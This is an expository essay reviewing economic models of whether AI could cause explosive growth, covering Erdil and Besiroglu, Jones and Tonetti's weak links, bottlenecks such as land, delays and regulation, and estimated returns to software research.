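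Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

L counts both people and AI workers, and K is all other capital. People invest a share s of output, partly in AI workers that cost c dollars each and partly in other capital. With twice as many AI workers and twice as much other capital, the economy produces twice as much, which pays for twice as much investment in both. Growth therefore settles at a constant rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu put in American figures for capital and the workforce and find that this rate is at least 30% a year if c is no more than 150,000 · s^(10/7). Rearranging their condition gives the growth rate at any price:

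growth rate = 30% · s · (150,000/c)^0.7

| Price of an AI worker | Growth if people invest 20% of output | Growth if they invest 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 12% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 26% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 60% |
| $5,000 | 65% | 130% |

Their own estimate of the price is $15,000, based on 2023 computing prices and a rough estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations per second. If the brain performs ten times as many, the price is $150,000, and they agree that explosive growth then looks unlikely unless computers get cheaper.

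The formula also ignores depreciation. If all the machines lost 30% of their value each year, every growth rate in the table would be 30 points lower. An economy that invested 20% of its output in workers that cost $15,000 each wouldn't grow at all. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people could invest 40% instead, as some East Asian countries have. But their price estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years, so heavy depreciation is realistic for computers. And 40% would be a very high investment rate for the whole world.

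Other errors could make the estimate too high or too low. Robots would add to the price, and an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost around $100,000. But computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, a rate that would cut them tenfold in just over eight years. Better software could also let AI do more work than a brain with the same computing power.

A more basic objection, which Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept, is about who would consume the extra output. When a population doubles, output can double because twice as many people need food, clothes and houses. If the new workers are machines, nobody counts what they consume, so the same number of people have to consume twice as much for output to double. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times without any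 new technology. This seems right for a few decades of fast growth, but it becomes less convincing as incomes rise beyond anything people have experienced.

*GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research group Epoch AI, describes the transition in more detail. The share of tasks that AI can do rises by the same amount each time developers increase the computing power used for training by a given multiple. The number of AI workers on those tasks depends on how much computing power is left to run them. Unautomated tasks limit output until AI can do them too. A planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the population's lifetime consumption, but expanding too quickly raises costs. As automation nears completion, investment can increase the supply of labour, and growth approaches the constant-rate case.

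GATE holds technology outside computing constant, mostly for mathematical reasons. If AI could improve technology in general, output would reach infinity for many parameter values, and the model's planner can't evaluate infinite consumption. Epoch AI concedes that holding technology constant may make the results far too conservative. Using a planner biases the results the other way, because real firms receive only part of the benefit of their research and would invest less than the planner does. An optional setting corrects for this second bias.

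Other models of the same kind give high growth rates. In a 2001 model by Hanson, growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which he expected computing capacity to improve. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI takes over all work within 20 years and growth rises from about 2% to 18%.

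With technology fixed, the economy can grow at a constant rate only if production doesn't depend on natural resources at all. If 5% of income goes to natural resources, each tenfold increase in machines lowers output per machine by about 11%, so the growth rate slowly falls.

### Technology improves as well

In one of their examples, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, let machines do all the work while technology improves at a constant rate, g, for reasons outside the model. Output is then Y = A · K, and

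growth rate of Y = g + s·A − δ

where δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose people invest a quarter of output, a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents a year, 5% of machines wear out and technology improves by 1% a year. Output grows by 4.3% at first. After about 70 years technology has doubled, so each machine produces twice as much, and output grows by 12.7%. Growth reaches 30% after about 140 years. It has no upper limit, but output is still finite at any date.

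The acceleration is much stronger if some output is also spent on research, because output growth then speeds up technology too. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if the returns to research, r, plus the combined exponent on the accumulable inputs exceed 1. That exponent is 1−ℓ, so this is the familiar condition r > ℓ. With r at 0.32, land and other fixed inputs could earn almost a third of income without stopping the acceleration.

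Exceeding the threshold doesn't determine how fast growth speeds up. The following simulation keeps the numbers from the last example and adds natural resources, which receive 5% of income. Research receives a constant share of output, and r is 0.25, Roodman's figure for recent American data. In the first column, a constant number of people do the work and ℓ is 0.7. In the last column, each dollar invested buys twice as many machines.

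| Year | People do the work | Machines, fixed technology | Machines, improving technology | The same, machines at half the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 15% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 20% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 2.8% | 6.9% | 33% |
| 40 | 0.9% | 2.7% | 8.4% | above 33% |
| 60 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 14% | above 33% |
| 80 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 31% | above 33% |

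With these modest numbers, the economy spends the first few decades growing somewhat faster than the world economy has in recent decades. Growth reaches 30% in year 79, and unless a limit is added to the equations, output becomes infinite shortly before year 100.

Growth speeds up slowly because people have to build the machines out of savings. If an economy invests a quarter of its output, it can grow by 30% a year only when better technology has raised the annual output of a dollar's worth of machines to about $1.20, from 33 cents at the start. In the long run, ignoring depreciation, the growth rate in this model is proportional to K^(r−ℓ), so each tenfold increase in machines multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.6. The formula for B in Roodman's model makes growth accelerate much faster because it assumes that capital always keeps pace with output.

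Halving the price of machines brings 30% growth forward by half a century, to year 28. Whether explosive growth comes within a few decades of full automation therefore depends at least as much on the price of machines as on the returns to research. When growth reaches 30%, output is about 160 times its starting level, compared with more than 4,000 times in the slower simulation. It is a big assumption that land would still earn only 5% of income in an economy 4,000 times as large.

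### Automating research but not production

Aghion, Jones and Jones also consider an economy in which AI does all the research while people continue to make the goods. With K now standing for the machines that do research, technology follows

Ȧ = K · A^φ

The number of workers is constant, so output is proportional to technology. People invest part of this output in more research machines. Aghion and colleagues prove that if φ is greater than 0, technology and output become infinite at a finite date.

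This condition is demanding. When λ is 1, as it is here, a φ above 0 means an r above 1, but modern estimates of r for the whole economy are about a third. Labour is the only input to production besides technology in this example, so ℓ is 1. If people also used machines to make goods, ℓ would fall to about 0.7, which is still well above the estimates of r.

Automating research therefore helps growth less than one might expect unless AI takes over production too. Trammell and Korinek similarly find, in their review of the literature, that automating production alone would sharply raise growth, whereas automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

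AI can still help without doing all the research. Suppose it takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, and that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. The same number of researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so research effort grows as if their number were rising. In the long run,

growth rate of A = r · (growth from automation + growth in the number of researchers)

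If AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automation adds 2 percentage points a year to the growth of effective research input. With r at one-third and the number of researchers falling by 0.5% a year, technology would grow by 0.5% a year indefinitely. This would remove the ceiling that a shrinking population otherwise puts on technology, but growth would stay exponential and rather slow.

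### Software research on a fixed stock of computers

AI companies might automate their own research long before robots can build houses. If they couldn't get more computers, they could add AI researchers only by writing more efficient software, so that each computer could run more of them.

Let S be the number of AI researchers that the existing computers can run. If these researchers do all the work on software efficiency,

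growth rate of S = k · S^λ / S^β

where β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find and k is a constant. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as an r above 1. Here r refers to software research alone, and it needn't equal the value for the whole economy. The threshold is 1 because every input except software is fixed.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and λ is 1.

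| r for software | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.4 | 9.8 months | 8.1 months | 6.6 months | 4.8 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6.0 months | 4.2 months | 3.3 years |

At r = 0.7, doubling the number of AI researchers eventually makes the software only 62% more efficient, so the number of researchers grows by a smaller percentage in the next round. At r = 1.4, software efficiency rises by 164%, which is more than enough to double the number of researchers again. Gains could still be large with r below 1. Four doublings of efficiency in under seven years, for example, would be a sixteenfold improvement.

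*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same threshold and distinguishes gains in efficiency from gains in capability. Greater efficiency increases the number of AI researchers, so it plays the role of population growth in Jones's model. Greater capability alone can't sustain an acceleration, because the number of AI researchers stays the same. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the usual calculation also assumes research can be divided among any number of researchers, which is implausible when AI makes that number enormous.

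Faster software progress would not necessarily speed up economic growth to the same degree. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most about 100 million AI workers as efficient as a human brain. A thousandfold gain in software efficiency would raise that limit to about 100 billion, but those workers would still need laboratories, factories and power stations to produce most things.

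*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models software together with the rest of the economy. In the model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, output reaches infinity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

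In the model, an r below 1 in software need not rule out accelerating growth if better software leads to better chips and more money for research. The six-year figure is much less certain. It is far shorter than the decades in the simulation above because software progress starts out much faster than progress in the whole economy, and because Davidson and colleagues extend those trends well beyond anything yet observed.

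### Growth before AI can do everything

r can exceed ℓ without machines doing every job. In a Cobb-Douglas production function, automating some tasks moves their share of income from labour to capital. With r at 0.25 and natural resources earning 5% of income, growth would start to accelerate once labour earned less than 20%. If labour now earns 65%, AI would have to take over about 70% of the work by value. Aghion and colleagues likewise find that a singularity is possible without full automation in the Cobb-Douglas case.

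Aghion and colleagues doubt that this case is realistic. In a Cobb-Douglas model by the economist Joseph Zeira, the long-run growth rate is g/(1−α), where α is the share of tasks that machines do. With g at 1%, growth would be 1.5% if machines did a third of the tasks, 3% if they did two-thirds and 10% if they did nine-tenths. The model implies that growth should have risen steadily as machines took over tasks during the past two centuries, but it hasn't. Aghion and colleagues therefore assume that tasks are complements. Spending on automated tasks then shrinks as they get cheaper, and the tasks still done by people limit output.

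Erdil and Besiroglu argue that partial automation could cause a burst of explosive growth even then. Suppose people still do a fraction f of the tasks and AI does the rest in practically unlimited amounts. Everyone moves to the remaining tasks, so each of these gets 1/f times as many people. Output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly tasks substitute for one another. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). The last column gives the longest time over which the change could happen while growth still averaged 30% a year.

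| Tasks people still do | Elasticity of substitution | Output rises by a factor of | Time at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 16 | 11 years |
| 25% | 0.33 | 8 | 8 years |
| 10% | 0.5 | 100 | 18 years |
| 10% | 0.33 | 32 | 13 years |

They consider elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87 plausible, based on estimates for capital and labour in the United States. Substitution between tasks could be harder than between capital and labour, which would make the gains smaller.

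This is the weakest of their three arguments, as they acknowledge. The table assumes unlimited AI work on every automated task. If AI could do only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Nobody knows how small f will get. If automation took 80 years, even a hundredfold gain would mean average growth of only about 6% a year.

### How likely they think it is

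Aghion and colleagues give no probability for the singularities, which they present as examples of what particular assumptions imply. They describe the paper as speculation meant to guide future research. Epoch AI doesn't offer a forecast with GATE either. Users choose the parameters, and Epoch AI calls several of the most important ones highly uncertain.

Tom Davidson's main argument in his 2021 report on explosive growth is that machines able to replace workers would bring back the increasing returns that made growth accelerate before the demographic transition. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year this century, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI.

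Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance that widespread automation and then explosive growth will happen by 2100. Their estimate is considerably more optimistic than Davidson's because it isn't conditional on AI being developed. They warn against confidence in the number because it requires applying the models to growth rates far outside the range in which anyone has tested them. They think the argument from increasing returns is fairly strong, but are more hesitant about the argument from AI workers alone because it relies on so many simplifications.

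The models published in 2026 differ on how much human labour limits growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the result by Davidson and colleagues with work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which AI can automate both production and research but slowly improving human labour holds growth back. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly AI takes over the last tasks, which growth theory can't determine.

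### What history adds

History makes the second case more credible, because a similar loop seems to have sped up growth until families got smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu count this as evidence for their argument, along with the fact that long-run growth has not far exceeded the fastest sustained population growth. A theory that explains both the acceleration and its end deserves more attention than one invented to describe AI.

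But the historical record doesn't show that machines will be able to do all human work, or what they will cost if they can. Returns to research may also have been higher when the old loop operated, since the estimates of r from ancient data are several times the modern ones. The constant-growth case needs only cheap enough machines and enough saving, so it doesn't depend on history.

Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a large increase in output. But his forecast is based only on past levels of world output, so it isn't separate evidence that AI will restore the feedback from output to labour.

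## What could keep AI-driven growth from accelerating

In models of AI, growth accelerates when output can buy more of nearly every input to production. Critics object that people will still have to do some of the work, that land and energy will run short, that building takes time, and that governments or consumers may hold AI back. Each objection changes a particular part of the model, so we can estimate roughly how much growth it would prevent.

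### Tasks that only people can do

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one input or task with another. If it is 0.5, then when one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use only 0.5% more of it relative to the other. When the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential, and an unlimited amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

Suppose an economy consists of two equally important groups of tasks, office work (X) and hands-on work (H). With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

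Y = 1 / (0.5/X + 0.5/H)

Both groups start at 1, so output is also 1. AI then increases the amount of office work, while hands-on work stays the same.

| Office work | Output | Share of spending on office work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| unlimited | 2 | 0% |

Suppose an economy initially spends equally on office work and hands-on work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If hands-on work stays fixed, even unlimited office work only doubles output. Office work also becomes so cheap that almost all spending goes to hands-on work. This is an example of what economists call Baumol's cost disease, in which activities that are essential but hard to improve take up a growing share of spending and so increasingly determine how fast the economy grows. If office work grew by 10% a year and hands-on work by 1%, this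 economy would grow by 5.5% a year at first, 2.3% after 20 years and 1.1% after 50.

Something similar has happened with computers. In a talk the San Francisco Fed published as *Chad Jones* (2025), Charles Jones points out that the share of American output paid to computers has fallen from about 3% to 2% over 25 years, because prices fell faster than the number of computers rose.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". They show that if tasks with a share s of total costs become unlimited and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

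(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The table applies their formula. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and they put cognitive work at about a third.

| Unlimited tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (one-third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
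| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

These estimates understate the gains if workers can change jobs. In the example with two groups, half the workforce no longer has office work to do. If all of them moved to hands-on work, its output would double too, and total output would be four times its original level instead of twice. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates of the gains from partial automation are much larger because they assume that everyone moves. The true gain is probably somewhere in between, since an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician.

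### What happens as the remaining tasks disappear

The main reply to the weak-links objection is that the limit on output rises as AI becomes able to do more tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and no one changes jobs, output can be at most 1/f times its original level, where f is the share of tasks that AI can't do. The limit is 2 times the original level when f is a half, 10 times when it is a tenth and 100 times when it is a hundredth. If AI can do every task, weak links no longer limit output.

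Steady progress in automation would therefore produce very uneven growth. Suppose AI takes over 1% of the original tasks each year and can perform them in unlimited amounts. Output rises by 2% in the year when the share of tasks left to people falls from 50% to 49%, by 11% when it falls from 10% to 9%, and by 100% when it falls from 2% to 1%. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point with a simulation and conclude that it is hard to describe a path to full automation without explosive growth near the end.

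Automation could keep slowing, however, if the last tasks are much harder to automate than the others. Jones and Tonetti suggest candidates such as calming a patient with dementia during the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If 5% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, however good the machines become.

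### Jones and Tonetti's growth paths

Jones and Tonetti simulate how long AI-driven growth takes to accelerate. In their model, people invest output in research, and better ideas improve machines faster than they improve workers. Firms replace workers in a task once machines can do it more cheaply. Automation then raises output, which pays for more research.

The model is based on American history. Machines performed an estimated 33% of a fixed list of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and their productivity at a given task rose at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks to these fast-improving machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of later TFP growth in private business would have been lost.

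The first scenario assumes that machines keep improving as they have in private business as a whole. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Over the next 75 years, growth is almost the same whether AI eventually does every task or 3% of tasks always need people. Several decades of ordinary growth would therefore be poor evidence that growth will never explode.

In the other version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. The numbers differ between the March 2026 draft of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) and the slides Jones presented in May.

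| | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2020 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13% |
| Income in 2040, relative to the old trend | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

In this version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. American income per person wasn't growing by 4% a year in 2020, so the dates are better read as years since machines began to improve at this pace. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect something in between.

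The slow scenario depends on an uncertain estimate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge what share of each was automated in different years, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and workers improve in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year in machines' favor to 0.1.

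Its long-run result is also sensitive. In the middle case, where the share of tasks that need people approaches zero but never reaches it, growth eventually settles at

growth of income per person = n · Φ / (1 − Φ)

The feedback parameter Φ is the percentage by which income per person rises, through better ideas, when output rises 1%. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95. With population growing 1% a year, income growth would then very slowly approach 19% a year, compared with 9% if Φ were 0.90. If Φ were above 1, growth would accelerate without limit. The historical data are far too rough to distinguish these values.

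Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti's paper, argues that even their fast scenario is too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that AI will automate tasks sooner than they assume.

### Land, energy and running out

Some inputs would remain scarce even if AI could do all the work. Erdil and Besiroglu consider land, energy and capital the most plausible constraints. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. By their estimate, energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it equalled the sunlight reaching the Earth. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold even if each dollar of output needed as much land and energy as it does now. At 30% a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 18 years, so explosive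 growth could still happen before land or energy limits stopped it.

Heat could become a problem before energy supply does, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Erdil and Besiroglu put current energy use at 0.01% of incoming sunlight. If that is right, a hundredfold rise powered by nuclear reactors would add heat equal to 1% of sunlight. A simple radiation calculation, which ignores clouds, ice and water vapour, gives about 0.7°C of warming for that rise and about 7°C for a thousandfold rise. Solar panels would add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need land.

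The hundredfold estimate also leaves out minerals. If each dollar of output kept requiring the same amount of copper, the copper supply would also have to grow by 30% a year.

Land can be a weak link in the same way as human work, so it could limit growth even if there is physical room to expand. If natural resources receive 5% of income and their elasticity of substitution with everything else is 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula limits output to 20 times its current level, even with unlimited machines and labour. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in under 12 years. Better technology could raise the limit by using less land, for example with taller buildings or greenhouses.

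A fixed amount of land only slows growth, but resources that production uses up can make output fall. In Roodman's simulation with slowly renewing natural resources, output explodes early and then collapses as the resources run out. Losing an input with a small share of income can greatly reduce output. With the exponents of his main example, resources have a 10% share, and losing nine-tenths of them directly reduces output by only 21%. But lower output supports fewer people and less capital, which reduces output further. If technology stays the same, output ends up 90% lower.

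In a real economy, unlike in this simulation, rising prices would encourage people to use less of a scarce resource and look for substitutes. Very fast growth would leave them less time to adjust, and prices do little to signal scarcity when nobody owns the resource, as with a stable climate.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Growth rates have risen by a factor of about 30 since farming began, and one major bottleneck, population growth, appeared in that time. Applying a statistical rule for rare events to this record gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth rates rise another tenfold. They think the true chance is much lower, partly because there is room for growth in land and energy, but one past bottleneck is very little evidence either way.

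### Building and testing take time

New technologies have usually taken decades to affect the whole economy. Jones says electricity and computers took about 50 years, because firms had to redesign factories and reorganise work around them. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 race that showed they were possible.

A delay that happens once only postpones growth. If robots arrive ten years late, the economy follows the same path ten years later. The effect is different if every round of investment takes time. Suppose an economy would grow at rate a if new machines started working immediately, but each takes T years to build and install. The machines that start work today were paid for when the economy was smaller, so actual growth, g, is given by

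g = a · e^(−gT)

| Growth without delays | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 20% | 15% |
| 100% | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| 1,000% | 175% | 110% | 57% |

(The rates are continuously compounded.)

Repeated delays slow growth a lot but don't cap its rate. With a five-year delay, an economy can still grow by 30% a year, but only if it would have grown by about 134% a year without the delay. Delays do rule out a finite-time singularity, because if every investment takes at least a year to pay off, next year's output depends on what people have already built, which is finite.

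In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, spreading investment over a few years reduces growth only slightly. They add that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so explosive growth, at about 30% a year, would be only twice the fastest rate already seen, and AI would help with the building. But China was copying factories and machines that already existed elsewhere, which the whole world can't do.

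Experiments can also cause repeated delays. AI can suggest which drug to test next, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Running more trials at once helps only when they don't depend on each other's results. Delays alone would not set a firm upper limit on growth, which would require an essential input that can grow only at a certain rate however much people spend on it. Human labour is such an input now.

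Automation may be slow if AI needs far more computing power to learn some tasks than others. Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation will come at most 30 to 40 years after AI first has a noticeable effect on the economy. If output rose 10,000-fold at a steady rate, it would grow 12% a year over 80 years, or 26% a year over 40 years. Even the faster rate is below their threshold of 30%, though they expect most of the growth to come near the end of the period.

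### Rules, tastes and saving

Governments could limit how much computing power developers use for training, restrict the use of copyrighted data, or require human supervision in places such as courts and hospitals. In the model, a supervision rule has the same effect as a task that AI can't do.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold back growth for long. A country that restricted AI would give up enormous gains in income and perhaps military power, and enforcement would get harder as developers learned to train the same systems with less computing power. They compare such restrictions to Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad. From the 1780s to the 1840s, the law banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery, but smugglers got workers and machines out of the country until Parliament repealed the bans.

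This example shows that it is hard to stop technology from spreading abroad. It is weaker evidence on whether a government can restrict firms at home, where it can inspect a hospital or a data centre. Some countries have restricted nuclear power for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI will be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control because countries wanted them so much.

Firms might also choose to limit their use of AI. If it produces false information or pursues the wrong goals, they will keep people in charge of important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could prevent explosive growth if people still did a quarter of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was about a third, because output would then rise at most eightfold.

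Accidents or attacks could make governments and firms more cautious. In the published version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may hasten its harms. Nearly all of the economy's links must improve before it grows much faster, but someone who uses AI to break a single link, such as the financial system, can do great damage.

Consumers may prefer people for some tasks even when machines do them better. Phones can beat the world chess champion, yet chess between people is more popular than ever. Erdil and Besiroglu think that 5–10% of tasks might be like this, and that consumers' elasticity of substitution is about 0.7. If people keep a tenth of the tasks and all workers move to those tasks, output can still rise about 2,000-fold. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, it can rise only 27-fold, which is still more than 12 years of growth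 at 30% a year.

Incentives to invest could be a bigger obstacle than these calculations suggest. In the two-group example, a hundredfold increase in office work reduces its share of spending from 50% to 1%. The firms that sell it earn about 96% less in total, so they have little reason to expand that far. But as office work gets cheaper, spending shifts towards the remaining tasks, which makes automating them more profitable.

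People who expect to be much richer also have less reason to save. In the standard model of saving, with a constant return on investment,

growth of consumption = (return − impatience) / θ

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If machines return 32% a year after depreciation and impatience is 2%, growth is 30% when θ is 1 and only 15% when it is 2. Economists often use values in this range, so people's own choices could keep growth below the explosive threshold even if the technology allowed it. Erdil and Besiroglu mention this effect, but note that AI could also increase saving by raising returns and by concentrating wealth among people who save a lot.

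### Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict

Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each objection is to prevent explosive growth on its own.

| Objection | Likely to prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|
| Regulation | unlikely |
| Land, energy and other fixed inputs | unlikely |
| Slow automation | unlikely |
| Difficulty of making AI do what people want | unlikely |
| Statistics that miss the growth | unlikely |
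| Research harder than expected | very unlikely |
| Preference for human work | very unlikely |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | very unlikely |
| Fundamental physical limits | very unlikely |

If AI made the economy grow very fast, statisticians would probably notice. Counting free online services, for example, would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to measured American growth between 1995 and 2014. The rising difficulty of research probably matters less, because cheap AI workers could produce fast growth even without better technology.

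Electricity, antibiotics and computers left American growth at about 2% a year, which is one reason to doubt that AI will accelerate it. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could simply do the same. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of them could replace labour in general, so economies still couldn't turn extra output into more workers. This is a good reply if AI can do nearly all work, but it isn't evidence that AI can.

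Even if each of the nine objections is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, the chance that at least one does could be high. If the five "unlikely" ones each had a 15% chance, the other four each had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the combined chance would be 64%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections aren't independent, because several depend on the same elasticity of substitution, and if AI is very good at solving problems, it will help people get around most of the bottlenecks. They give less attention to how objections that aren't decisive alone could combine. A two-year delay, somewhat lower saving and a few protected professions could together reduce growth from 40% to 15%.

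They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all tasks, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. In their introduction, they give the same even odds without this condition, which would make sense only if such AI were almost certain to be developed. They argue for the conditional estimate, and it is the one to compare with Davidson's 30%, which also assumes that sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

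### Why the estimates differ so much

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity is Daron Acemoglu's from 2024. He found that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years, or under 0.1 percentage points a year, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. He used Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement raises the whole economy's productivity by the size of the improvement multiplied by the share of output it affects. For example, if tasks worth 5% of output become 14% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.7%.

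Other economists questioned his inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of calculation later in 2024 and got about 0.7 percentage points a year. For the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Alex Arnon and Kent Smetters estimated in 2025 that AI could affect roughly 10% of American output in the short run and 15% within two decades, with average labour-cost savings of about 25%.

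More recent estimates are much higher. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer expected growth from how much companies are investing in AI. They estimate a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of additional growth by 2030, and an expected long-term growth rate of about 7% a year. The range is wide, so investment data can give only a very rough estimate, which may be too high if companies are investing too much.

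Weak links explain only part of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of it to economists taking weak links more seriously. But both of Jones and Tonetti's versions have an elasticity of 0.3, and growth in 2040 is still close to 2% in one and around 10% or more in the other. The difference comes from how fast machines improve and therefore how fast they take over tasks.

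Acemoglu also considers slower and more limited automation than Erdil and Besiroglu do. He asks how much AI will add to output in ten years if it makes a limited set of tasks somewhat cheaper, while they ask what would happen if AI could do almost everything. Both could be right, but his method can't be extended to their case, because Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes and leaves out any feedback from higher output to more AI. The elasticity matters most between these cases, when AI does most tasks but not all.

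Economists and people in the AI industry may also disagree less than their best-known members do. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median academic economist and the median AI company employee both expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but predicted that the American economy would grow by only 2.5% a year, half a percentage point more than the usual medium-run forecast.

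## How strong the feedback from AI is measured to be

AI can feed back into growth only if research improves AI software, the improved AI does more of the research, firms turn the results into products, and the revenue pays for more computing power. The available measurements suggest that AI already speeds up its own development, but probably not enough for the process to accelerate by itself.

### Returns to research on software

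If AI did all software research on a fixed stock of computers, progress would accelerate when r for software is above 1. Researchers usually estimate this r as they do r for the whole economy, by dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research input. Efficiency doubles when a new program needs half as much computation to perform as well as an old one.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* measures research input as the number of tests that developers run on proposed changes, and output as the gain in playing strength, converted into the extra computing time that would produce the same gain. This gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 1.12.

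Epoch AI also estimates r for computer vision, for reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) and for two kinds of program that solve mathematical problems. All four median estimates are above 1, but none is significantly above 1. Each relies on a single average growth rate for efficiency and uses the number of publishing authors as the research input.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models using two measures of research input. Counting published papers gives an r above 1. The other measure combines staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In continuously compounded terms, staff grew by 85% a year and computing power by 130%. Computing accounts for about two-thirds of research costs, so total input grew by about 115% a year. Software efficiency grew by 110% a year, or roughly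 threefold, which makes r about 0.96.

Both measures miss research done elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would probably raise r.

A larger problem is that AI can replace researchers but not the computers they use for experiments. If labour and computing combine in a Cobb-Douglas function and labour's share is one-third, only a third of r counts towards the threshold. The OpenAI estimate then falls from 0.96 to 0.32. If experiments are harder to replace than this function assumes, the feedback is weaker still. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses changes in the relative prices of the two inputs to estimate how easily one replaces the other,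 but its results are inconclusive.

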